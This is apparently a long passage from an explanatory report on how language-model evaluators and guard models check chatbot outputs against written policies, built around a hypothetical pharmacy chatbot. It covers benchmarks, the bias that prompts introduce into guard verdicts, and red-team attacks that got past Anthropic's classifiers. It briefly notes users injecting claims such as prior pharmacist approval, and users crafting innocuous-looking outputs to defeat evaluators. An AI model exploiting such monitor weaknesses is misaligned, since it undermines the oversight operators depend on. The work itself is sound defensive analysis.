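On separate rules, distractors cause few of the errors. Rules that the chatbot directly follows or breaks often account for more than 90% of a model's mistakes. In 54% of the errors of this kind that *SafePyramid* sampled from GPT-5.5, the model had matched words in the conversation without checking what the rule covered. For example, one rule forbade the chatbot from suggesting that an AI could qualify as a co-author by writing enough of a paper. GPT-5.5 reported a violation, although the chatbot had said that "some might argue" for this and then that most guidelines rule it out.

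When GPT-5.5 was misled by a distractor, it had usually overlooked a qualifying word. For example, one rule forbade giving exact deadlines for deleting biometric data, but GPT-5.5 applied it to a chatbot that had said to delete the data "after the event, perhaps". Similarly, an evaluator that overlooked the word "personal" in the pharmacy's rule 1 would flag "Doses differ from patient to patient."

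Some errors affect the list of broken rules more than the overall verdict. In *SafePyramid*, a condition that applies makes another rule stricter, and only that other rule belongs on the list. GPT-5.5 wrongly listed conditions about twice per 100 conversations when the policy used ordinary terms, and 26 times per 100 when it used invented frameworks. Such a mistake would often not matter to an operator who only wants to know whether an output breaks the policy, but it would misdirect cases if the operator sends each broken rule to a different team.

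Like extra reasoning effort, letting a model work in several steps helps mainly with harder policies. Claude Code is a coding agent that can break a task into parts and check intermediate results. On a sample of 900 cases, running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code raised its exact-match rate on policies with exceptions and conditions from 33.3% to 41.1%. Its rate on policies made up of separate rules stayed at about 58%.

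### How good the correct answers are

Language models wrote the test and most of its labels. Grok 4.1 wrote the conversations, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote the policies for one level. The three models that had not written a policy then voted on whether the chatbot had broken each rule, and their majority vote set the label. Before voting on an invented framework, a model had to pass a short quiz on the framework's terms. Human experts reviewed random samples in two rounds and removed any case they disputed or found ambiguous. They agreed with the models on over 90% of what they reviewed.

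The 90% figure is more reassuring if it counts whole conversations than if it counts single rules. If it counts conversations, a perfect evaluator could score at least about 90% on exact match, and nearly all the errors in the table come from the evaluators rather than the labels. If it counts single rules, and a tenth of the labels were wrong independently, a perfect evaluator would match all 16 labels only 18% of the time. Several models score above 50%, so the labels must be better than in this second case, unless the evaluators make the same mistakes as the models that produced the labels.

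GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 may share mistakes with the models that voted, because they are closely related to some of them. Being related to a voter evidently doesn't guarantee a high score, though. Grok 4.3 did badly on all but the separate rules, even though Grok 4.1 voted at every level. The test also lacks a human baseline, so nobody knows how often a trained reviewer would produce the exact list for a policy of 33 rules in unfamiliar terms, and it may not be often.

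### Other accuracy tests and newer models

OpenAI's multi-policy test of gpt-oss-safeguard also demands a perfect answer, since the model's labels under all the policies must match the reference labels.

| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
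| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

On the multi-policy task, even the smaller guard model matched the much more capable GPT-5. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages that users sent to a chatbot, the differences are small. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each input came with, so the scores in the first column can't be converted into accuracy per policy. If errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies and about 93% with ten.

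OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform an evaluator that has only the written policy. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. Such labels record how experts decided thousands of borderline cases, and the policy leaves out much of that information, so the evaluator must guess how the experts would have decided.

Results also depend heavily on who made the test. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model called AdaGuard (not Capital One's model of the same name) to judge records of AI agents' actions against policies of 1 to 100 rules. On their own test set, the largest version of AdaGuard found the exact set of broken rules in 77.1% of cases, compared with 52.7% for GPT-5.2. On DynaBench, GPT-5.2 scored higher, at 82.9% compared with 70.7% for AdaGuard.

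AdaGuard's exact match was as high for policies of 51 to 100 rules as for the whole test set. Adding rules therefore doesn't always add errors as the independence calculation assumes, perhaps because most rules in a very long policy are plainly irrelevant to a given case. GPT-5.2 caught more of the violations than AdaGuard (93.8% versus 82.2%) but also flagged far more of the compliant records (about 42% versus 3%). For the pharmacy, where only one output in 50 is a violation, GPT-5.2 would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

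*SafePyramid*'s scores predate the GPT-6 models, but a related test from October 2026 gives some idea of the progress since. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 240 cases from areas such as tax, procurement and cybersecurity, with the facts scattered over several files. The models had to find the relevant rules in the original documents and apply them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55.3%, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5.

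Most of that gain seems to come from applying rules. GPT-6.1 Sol led by about two points when the models only had to identify the relevant rules, and by about eight when Yuan and colleagues supplied them. It scored 85.9% on the whole task for tax but only 26.9% for procurement. The tax and procurement rules are not content policies, and the files add a difficulty that *SafePyramid* lacks, so these scores don't predict how GPT-6.1 Sol would do on that benchmark. But they suggest that applying written rules to a complicated case was still hard for models in the autumn of 2026.

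### Different wording and different evaluators

A test with an answer key measures how often an evaluator is right. Without a key, one can still check whether the evaluator's verdicts stay the same when nothing relevant has changed.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the definition of harm fixed and varied the rest of the evaluator's prompt. Six chatbot models answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer with 12 different prompts. The prompts varied in whether Claude was told to assess the answer claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether it was given the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings meant to be equivalent.

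The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the evaluator called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, a difference of 24.2 points. Rewording the prompt within a single combination accounted for up to 20.1 points. One of the three wordings was stricter throughout, apparently only because it used phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" where another had "senior AI safety evaluator". Changing the prompt could also reverse a ranking. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one prompt, at 7.9% harmful answers compared with 5.8%, but safer with another, at 15.0% compared with 16.8%.

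The share of harmful verdicts on copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 and harassment didn't vary at all. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so it alone could move the overall rate by about ten points. The definition of harm probably explains the variation. It counts an answer as harmful if it contains specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, which suits a request for bomb-making instructions much better than a request for song lyrics. Where the definition gave little guidance, small differences in tone could change the verdict. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which of the 12 prompts was most accurate.

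Changing the evaluator can matter even more. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six evaluators on the same responses, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The evaluators answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it was safe, was a refusal or contained warnings. One group of 300 requests concerned regulated advice, such as financial advice, and automated decisions about people, and a second group of 56 concerned violence and other overt harms.

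The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, two evaluators that each flagged a random 10% of outputs would agree on 82% of them. When evaluators judged whether an English response was safe, alpha was 0.60 in the violence group and −0.04 in the advice group, where their answers matched about 74% of the time, no better than chance. Agreement was highest, at 0.90, on whether a response in the violence group was a refusal, which is directly visible in the text.

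Much of the disagreement about advice came from Claude Haiku 4.5. It rated most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a chatbot shouldn't give it at all, while the other evaluators mostly rated it safe. No policy specified whether a chatbot should give such advice, so neither view was a mistake. All six evaluators are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but the question would have been just as open for a stronger model.

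Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that the model was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out. Evaluators may therefore miss violations of rules like the pharmacy's rule 4, which the chatbot breaks by failing to mention emergency help. Changing how a response is presented can also change the verdict, even when the meaning stays the same.

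### Three sources of disagreement

When an evaluator's verdict differs from a reviewer's, the evaluator may be wrong. For example, it might flag "I can't tell you to take two tablets" under the pharmacy's rule 1. The remedy is a better evaluator or more reasoning.

In other cases the policy text is ambiguous. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Most adults take one or two tablets." One pharmacist reads "personal dose" in the policy as a dose addressed to this customer and passes the answer. Another reads it as any amount the customer could act on and flags the answer. A stronger evaluator can't resolve this, because the text supports both readings. The pharmacy has to decide what it meant and rewrite the rule. The copyright verdicts in Zhang's experiment seem to reflect the same kind of ambiguity.

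People who understand a rule the same way can still disagree about a case. If a customer writes, "I took a few extra last night and I feel odd," two experienced pharmacists may differ on whether this describes an overdose. The pharmacy could define an overdose by the number of tablets, which would make verdicts more consistent, but the definition would sometimes apply even when a pharmacist had good reasons to disagree. It may prefer to leave the judgment open and send such cases to a person.

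An operator can distinguish evaluator errors, unclear policy wording and reasonable differences of judgment by having several trained reviewers label the same outputs independently. If the reviewers agree with one another and the evaluator differs, the evaluator is probably at fault. If the reviewers disagree, the operator can ask which words of the policy they relied on, clarify those words, and have them label new cases. Any disagreement that remains after that is likely to be a reasonable difference of judgment. Skipping this step leads to bad decisions about which evaluator to buy. If two trained reviewers agree on only 85% of borderline outputs, an evaluator that agrees with one of them on 84% has little room to improve, and one that agrees with the same reviewer on 95% has probably learned that reviewer's habits.

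### Whether a perfect guard is possible

Better evaluators and clearer policies can reduce errors, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can achieve for some policies. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) states this limit precisely. The paper defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as an algorithm that receives a prompt and an output and always returns "block" or "pass". A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper also assumes that the chatbot can produce every finite string of characters.

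Under these assumptions, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can always determine whether a given string is forbidden. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, an algorithm can use it to check any string. The algorithm searches through all prompts and all the chatbot's random choices until the chatbot produces that string. The search must end, because the chatbot can produce every string. The algorithm then gives the prompt and the string to the guard, whose answer determines whether the string is forbidden.

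If a policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because adding a list of corrections to a guard with only finitely many would make it exact. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

An algorithm can check any text against a list of banned phrases, but none can check every program against a rule that forbids ever deleting the pharmacy's customer database. For any program P that never touches the database, we can write a second program that runs P and then deletes the database. The second program breaks the rule exactly when P eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program finishes. A guard that is itself a language model has the same limit, and better engineering can't remove it.

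The result has much less bearing on everyday accuracy than readers might infer from its title. Real chatbots stop at some maximum length, so they can produce only finitely many outputs, and for any finite set an exact guard exists in principle. The theorem also sets no minimum on the average error rate. If a finite collection of outputs covers all but a millionth of what a chatbot produces in practice, a guard could pass the permitted outputs in that collection and block everything else. It would let through nothing forbidden and would wrongly block less than one output in a million. For an undecidable policy, no general method can construct such guards for every collection, but the theorem does not rule out a very good guard for a particular use.

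The theorem doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 produces the wrong list for nearly half of *SafePyramid*'s easiest policies. Those errors come from misreading rules and conversations, and better models can correct them. The theorem also treats a policy as a fixed set of strings, but whether "Yes, you can take two of those every four hours" violates a policy may depend on the conversation.

Inspecting outputs cannot guarantee that a system will never produce a certain kind of output if that kind is defined by meaning or effect and the output is unrestricted. Amer and colleagues therefore sensibly advise setting a requirement that specifies a tolerated error rate, the use for which it holds and the attackers it allows for. Attackers need separate treatment because a low average error rate is a poor guide to how often someone who searches for the exceptions will succeed. If one use in 100 is an attack,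 one attack in ten gets a forbidden output past the guard, and each success costs at least $1,000, the expected loss is at least $1 per use, however well the guard handles ordinary customers.

When the harm comes from an action, checking the action can be much more reliable than judging the text that leads to it. If the pharmacy's chatbot can run programs, the pharmacy's software can block every command that would delete the customer database. Such a monitor is exact, provided it can check and stop every action before it takes effect. It doesn't have to predict what a program will eventually do. This doesn't help with rule 1, because a customer can act on a wrong dose as soon as the chatbot has written it, and the software can't block the customer's actions.

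## Whether the evaluator should see the user prompt

An evaluator that sees only the chatbot's replies can't enforce every rule in the pharmacy's policy, even though every rule concerns those replies. It can usually check rule 3, which protects customer data, because a reply like "Mrs Lane collected her insulin on Friday" breaks the rule whatever the user asked. Rule 1 is harder to check without the prompt, because "Yes, you can take two of those every four hours" breaks it only if "those" need a prescription. Checking rule 4 depends even more on the prompt. "Drink plenty of water and get some rest" is harmless advice for a customer with a cold, but it breaks the rule if the customer has just described an overdose.

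A rule is context-dependent if the evaluator can't always tell from the output alone whether the chatbot has broken it. Rules 1 and 4 are context-dependent, although some outputs clearly break rule 1 even without context, such as "Take two of your prescription painkillers tonight." The missing context isn't always in the prompt. For example, the evaluator needs the label to check a quotation under rule 2.

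### The limit on judging the output alone

Suppose the answer "Yes, you can take two of those every four hours" follows a question about a prescription medicine 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time it follows a question about a medicine sold without a prescription, for which the policy permits doses. An evaluator that sees only the output receives the same text in every case. If it always passes the answer, it is wrong 20% of the time, and if it always flags the answer, it is wrong 80% of the time. If it flags at random with probability *q*, its expected error rate is

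0.2(1 − *q*) + 0.8*q* = 0.2 + 0.6*q*,

which is lowest when *q* is zero. So no evaluator, however capable, can expect to be wrong on fewer than 20% of these cases. More generally, if a share *s* of the occurrences of some output break the policy, the lowest possible error rate on that output is the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*.

This limit can have a small effect on accuracy and still matter a great deal. Suppose 500 of the chatbot's 10,000 outputs are ambiguous in this way, and 100 of those 500 break rule 1. Passing all 500 lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, but the evaluator would miss half of the violations, because only 200 of the 10,000 outputs break the policy. Flagging all 500 would catch those 100 violations but raise 400 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

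The pharmacy could also reduce the ambiguity without showing the evaluator the prompt, by requiring the chatbot to name the medicine whenever it mentions an amount. The evaluator would then read "You can take two ibuprofen tablets" and have most of the information it needs. This doesn't work for rule 4, because a chatbot that overlooks an overdose won't mention it in its answer.

### The case for withholding the prompt

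The argument for withholding the prompt is that the policy governs outputs, and an output contains the evidence needed to judge it. On this view, the prompt adds only risks, since it can bias the verdict, contain instructions aimed at the evaluator, and expose whatever the user has disclosed.

The policy governs outputs, which determines what the evaluator should judge but not what evidence it may use. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, present a guard model that checks a chatbot's answer while the chatbot is still writing it. They label each training response by its own content, so a refusal counts as safe however harmful the request. Their guard still reads the prompt because, as they point out, whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends entirely on what the user asked for.

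The output alone contains the evidence needed to apply some rules, but not rules 1 and 4. Occasionally, the output is better evidence than the whole exchange. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven guard models on Chinese questions and answers. In one case, the user asks for a translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers as scaremongering, and the chatbot translates it faithfully. The benchmark's policy counts the answer as a violation because it repeats the harmful message without correcting it. The guard MD-Judge flagged the answer, but YuFeng-XGuard passed it, apparently because it treated the request as a harmless language task.

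An evaluator that saw only the translated sentence could not have made that mistake. But many operators would want to permit faithful translations, and under such a policy the evaluator would have to see the prompt to know that the sentence was a translation.

#### How the prompt biases a verdict

The best reason to withhold the prompt is that guard models often judge the request when they are supposed to judge the answer. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 250 matched pairs, in which the same safe response followed a safe prompt and then an unsafe one. The guard models had to classify the response, so their verdicts should have been the same for both prompts.

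| Guard model | Rise in "unsafe" verdicts after an unsafe prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, which probably explains why the prompt hardly affected them. ShieldGemma's score of zero is weak evidence on its own, because a guard that rarely flags anything also scores zero, and two of the three ShieldGemma models miss most violations in the same paper's accuracy tests. NemoGuard's result is more convincing because NemoGuard detects violations about as well as the guards that the prompt did bias. Much of the bias therefore seems avoidable without hiding the prompt.

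Lek and colleagues use Bayes' rule to separate the ways in which a prompt can affect a verdict. Write *P* for the prompt and *R* for the response. The odds that the exchange is unsafe are

[*p*(unsafe) / *p*(safe)] × [*p*(*P* | unsafe) / *p*(*P* | safe)] × [*p*(*R* | *P*, unsafe) / *p*(*R* | *P*, safe)].

The middle ratio measures how typical the prompt is of unsafe exchanges, and the last measures how typical the response is of unsafe answers to that prompt. A guard trained to predict a label from the whole conversation combines the two. Suppose safe and unsafe exchanges are equally common, and the prompt is 20 times as typical of unsafe exchanges as of safe ones. The response is a clear refusal, ten times as typical of safe answers as of unsafe ones. The odds are then 20 × 1/10, or two to one in favour of "unsafe", so the guard flags the refusal.

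The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, uses only the last ratio. It is built on a language model that fills in masked words, and it compares how well the model reconstructs the response when given the label "unsafe" with how well it does when given the label "safe". In the example, the odds would be one to ten and the refusal would pass. The prompt still helps the guard interpret the response, but it no longer counts as evidence against the response.

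Lenin and colleagues traced the bias to training data. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in their first training set, only 2.2% contained any safe text before the harm began. The guard could therefore do well in training by flagging answers at the start, based on the prompt. To test whether it had learned to do this, they prepared 332 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one that turned harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%.

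The paper argues that a guard that never flags only the safe answer in a pair must be deciding from the prompt. This goes a little too far, because a guard that ignored the answers completely would never get a pair right. Better evidence that the guard relies on the prompt is that it typically first flagged harmful answers 40 tokens before the harm began.

To fix this, they trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new responses, in which each safe response was paired with an unsafe one to the same prompt, and then averaged its parameters with the original's. False positives on six public benchmarks fell from 1,465 to 912. They had built the new data partly from the guard's errors on those same benchmarks, so the improvement on other data may well be smaller. An earlier attempt relabelled about 19,000 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. This halved the false-positive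 rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

Some guards raise few false alarms even when they see a risky prompt. Yang and colleagues measured how often seven guards flagged safe answers to reworded or disguised risky questions. Six guards flagged between 3% and 15% of these answers. The seventh, PolyGuard, flagged 69% overall and at least 98% for each of three kinds of role-play prompt. However, some of the low rates occur because the guards flag few answers of any kind. WildGuard had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 3%, but found only 23% of the violations.

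Extra context can also bias a verdict towards "safe". *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examines guards in systems that retrieve documents to help a chatbot answer. Adding harmless Wikipedia text made guards that check user requests return "safe" more often, which removed some false alarms but also caused the guards to miss unsafe content. Long conversations may cause a similar problem. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that models are worse at detecting harmful text when it makes up a small part of a long input, and that detection also depends on where the text appears.

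#### Instructions and private details in the prompt

A language model that reads a prompt may follow instructions in it. A customer could write that a pharmacist has already approved the answer, and a poorly designed evaluator might accept this. Withholding the prompt prevents the evaluator from seeing the claim there, but the customer could also ask the chatbot to repeat it in its answer, which the evaluator has to read. The evaluator needs to treat all the content it judges as material to assess, whether or not it sees the prompt.

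Withholding the prompt keeps a customer's own account of an illness out of the evaluator's input and logs, although redacting the prompt can provide part of the same protection.

### The case for showing the prompt

The argument for showing the prompt is that some rules depend on context, that the prompt supplies this context, and that the evaluator will use it correctly. Anyone can check whether a policy has such rules by reading it. If all its rules are like rule 3, there is little reason to show the prompt.

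The prompt often supplies only part of the missing context. A customer may ask, "Can I take two of these?" without naming the medicine. If the prompt identifies the medicine in three quarters of cases, and the rest have the same 20/80 split as before, the lowest possible error rate on the ambiguous answer falls from 20% to 5%. To reduce it further, the evaluator would need information from outside the conversation.

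The user may also be mistaken or lying. A customer who wants a dose for a prescription painkiller can say that it was bought over the counter, and an evaluator that accepts this will pass the answer. Rule 4 avoids this difficulty because it applies whenever the user describes an overdose, whether or not the description is true, so the evaluator needs no evidence beyond the conversation.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the evaluator will use the prompt correctly. In tests by Lek and colleagues, the prompt visibly affected six of the eight guards' verdicts on an unchanged response. An evaluator that has the prompt may also still fail to understand a disguised answer. All seven guards tested by Yang and colleagues could read the prompt, but for two kinds of disguise none found more than 27% of the violations. Seeing the prompt doesn't always help an evaluator find ordinary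 errors in an answer, either.

The case for showing the prompt is stronger when users are trying to defeat the evaluator. A user can sometimes get the chatbot to give an answer that looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the request. Judging outputs alone then becomes less reliable, because the user is deliberately producing ambiguous outputs that might otherwise be rare.

### Two studies of prompts and responses

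Two large studies from 2026 compare the safety of prompts with the safety of responses. They show that an evaluator needs to see the response, but not whether it also needs to see the prompt.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and collected 41,944 prompt-response pairs. The prompts came with labels from their source datasets. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, it agreed with one human annotator 95.4% of the time and with a second 92.6% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.6% of the time.

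The prompt label and the response label matched for only 50.46% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.06. Agreement was low almost entirely because the models rarely complied. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, so the two labels could have matched for at most about 50.7% of pairs.

The published figures imply that about 97% of the harmful responses followed prompts labeled malicious, but only about 7% of the responses to such prompts were harmful. The prompt label therefore had very high recall and very low precision as a predictor of harmful responses. Part of the mismatch arises because "malicious" means a harmful request in one of the source datasets and an attempt to inject instructions in two others.

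In this collection, 3.7% of all responses are harmful, compared with about 6.7% of responses to prompts labeled malicious. A guard trained on data in which harmful requests usually receive harmful answers will give the prompt far more weight than this small difference justifies, which helps to explain the false alarms described earlier.

Mishra and colleagues also trained five classifiers on prompts with their responses, then tested them on prompts with and without the responses. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the base rate, here 0.036. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.052 with the prompt alone and 0.885 with both. The other four scored between 0.38 and 0.51 with the prompt alone and between 0.65 and 0.71 with both.

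Llama Guard's large gain is less significant than it looks, because the classifiers were trained on prompts with responses and the researchers removed the responses only at test time. A classifier trained on prompts alone might have scored higher than 0.052, and the other four classifiers' scores suggest that prompts contain useful information. More importantly for the pharmacy, no classifier received the response without the prompt, so the experiment can't show how much the prompt contributes.

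*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a Microsoft study, reports human labels for 1,250 exchanges with GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Annotators rated the severity of each prompt and each response from 0 (safe) to 3 (high) in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of exchanges, equally severe in 36%, and more severe in 3%. Of the 40 more severe responses, 32 followed prompts the annotators had rated safe.

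An operator might try to save money by reviewing a response only when the prompt looks risky. In this sample, the operator would have reviewed roughly 850 of the 1,250 exchanges and still missed 32 of the 141 harmful responses (precision 0.128, recall 0.773). Of the 32 missed, 29 were at the lowest harmful level and none were at the highest. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and severity, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

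Hardly any harmful responses followed benign prompts in the first study, compared with nearly a quarter in the second. Different definitions of harm probably explain much of the gap. Mishra and colleagues count a response as harmful if it complies with a malicious intent, so a response to a benign prompt can hardly qualify. Hu and colleagues rate the severity of the response itself. If a policy uses the first definition, the evaluator needs the prompt to know whether there was a malicious intent, but under the second it can often do without the prompt.

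Withholding the prompt wouldn't remove every false positive, because responses can also contain misleading cues. Hu and colleagues examined 329 errors that a language model made in grading responses and found that 233 were false positives. The most common causes were educational or explanatory passages about a harmful subject and individual words that sounded harmful. For example, an evaluator could wrongly flag "An overdose of this medicine can damage the liver" even without seeing the prompt.

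### Comparing separate classifiers with one that reads the exchange

An experiment could settle whether the prompt helps by giving one evaluator the same policy and outputs, with and without the prompts, and comparing its verdicts with labels from people who had seen the policy, prompts and outputs. None of the studies above does this. Lek and colleagues change the prompt but always supply one. The result would depend heavily on the test cases. A test made up mostly of refusals to harmful requests would favour withholding the prompt, whereas many answers such as "Yes, you can take two of those" would favour showing it.

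The closest large comparison is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of stopping users from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older system had one classifier for the user's input and another that read only the output. The newer system had a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then reads the output together with it. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, so the newer system's greater robustness did not come from refusing more often.

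Hired testers then tried to defeat each system. An attack counted as a serious failure if it obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer by the study's scoring.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Failures per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
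| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Model protected | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |

The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but it used about 50% more computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, therefore reports that the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half. The counts are too small to support this claim with much confidence. If the two systems were equally robust and the failures independent, the exchange classifier would still account for two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time.

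The systems also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A more serious difference is that the exchange system used a larger model to read the outputs, which is also why it took more compute to run. Some of the improvement may have come from the larger model rather than from access to the prompt. The older system also read prompts, using a separate input classifier, so the experiment compares reading the prompt and output separately with reading them together.

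Even so, the result is reasonable evidence for showing the prompt when skilled users are attacking the system. The mechanism is plausible, and the one attack that defeated the exchange classifier on every question took 100 hours to find, against an average of 27 hours for the four that defeated the older system. The result is much weaker evidence for showing the prompt at a pharmacy whose customers mostly ask honest questions, where false alarms on harmless answers may matter more than determined attacks.

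### Using the prompt selectively

The simplest compromise between hiding the user prompt and letting it influence every verdict is to show it but restrict how the evaluator uses it. Many evaluation prompts, such as the one in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), include the user's message without restricting its use. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) adds a restriction, telling its evaluator to judge only the information the response supplies and not the harmful intent of the request.

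The pharmacy could be more specific: "Use the customer's message only to identify the medicine and to decide whether it describes an overdose." No published test shows how much such an instruction reduces the bias, but the pharmacy can find out by repeating two of the experiments above with its own evaluator. It can attach the same harmless answer to an innocent question and to an alarming one, and check that the verdict stays the same. It can also give the evaluator a compliant and a non-compliant answer to the same question, and check that the verdict changes. The answer in the first test must comply with the policy after either question, so "Yes, that's fine" would be a poor choice.

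#### Judging the output first

In a two-pass design, the evaluator first judges the output alone and reads the prompt only if it is unsure. The prompt therefore can't bias most verdicts, and most customers' messages never reach the evaluator. If the second pass costs three times as much as the first, running it on a tenth of the outputs adds 30% to the cost of the first pass, compared with 300% for running it on all of them.

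Anthropic's later systems achieve this kind of saving, although both of their stages use the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues put a small exchange classifier in front of a larger one, which handled only the roughly 10% of traffic that the small one flagged as suspicious. Testers found five serious failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4, though much of that came from newer models and other improvements. In the final version, the first stage uses Claude's internal activations, the intermediate results the model already computes when processing the conversation. Anthropic reports that this version adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

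Unlike Anthropic's design, a first pass that sees only the output must recognise when context is missing, and the most dangerous outputs may give no hint of it. "Yes, you can take two of those" obviously refers to a medicine it doesn't name, but "Drink plenty of water and get some rest" looks complete, so an evaluator would confidently pass it even if the customer had described an overdose.

For this reason, the rule should determine whether the evaluator consults the prompt, and the evaluator's confidence should matter only where the rule leaves room for doubt. The pharmacy could proceed as follows:

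- Rule 3: judge the output alone.
- Rule 1: judge the output alone if it names the medicine or mentions no amount, and otherwise consult the prompt.
- Rule 4: always check the prompt for a description of an overdose, and if there is one, check that the output directs the user to emergency help.

Rule 4 is broken exactly when the prompt describes an overdose and the output lacks the direction, so two simple evaluators could check it, one reading only the prompt and the other only the output. Rule 1 can't always be split this way, because an evaluator can't tell what "those" in the answer refers to without also reading the question.

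The pharmacy must also decide whether the prompt can be used to remove a flag as well as add one. Suppose the first pass flags "You can take two at a time", but the prompt mentions a vitamin tablet. Removing the flag is usually right, but it relies on the customer's word. A cautious pharmacy might allow the prompt to add a flag for any medicine, but to remove one only for medicines where a false statement could do little harm.

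#### Running both and reviewing disagreements

The pharmacy could also have the evaluator judge every output twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and have a pharmacist review the cases where the verdicts differ. The direction of the disagreement suggests what the pharmacist should look for.

| Output alone | With the prompt | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Flag | The prompt reveals a violation, or an alarming prompt has biased the verdict |
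| Flag | Pass | The prompt shows that the output is permitted, or a harmless-looking task has hidden a violation |

This is probably too expensive for every conversation, and if the guard is as sensitive to prompts as some of those above, reviewers would spend much of their time on refusals. It is more useful as a trial on a few hundred outputs before launch. If most disagreements are violations that only the prompt reveals, the pharmacy should show the evaluator the prompt. If most are false alarms caused by the prompt, the pharmacy should withhold it for rules that don't need it or choose another evaluator.

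Flagging an output whenever either check finds a violation may not improve results overall. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a similar experiment, which combined a general safety verdict with a separate classifier for categories of harm. Letting the classifier override the verdict raised F1 on one benchmark of harmful responses from 88.9 to 91.0, but lowered it slightly on three others, and the average stayed at 82.7. The combination caught more violations but raised false alarms by about as much.

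The two verdicts can agree and both be wrong, particularly when the same model produces them, because it may misread rule 1 in the same way with and without the prompt. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem when they labelled their benchmark with three language models. They sent every disagreement to a fourth model, and human experts then inspected 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the cases where all three differed. The experts also inspected a random 20% of the cases where all three models agreed. A pharmacist could likewise read a random sample of the answers that passed both checks.

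## Blind and informed evaluation: what else the evaluator may be told

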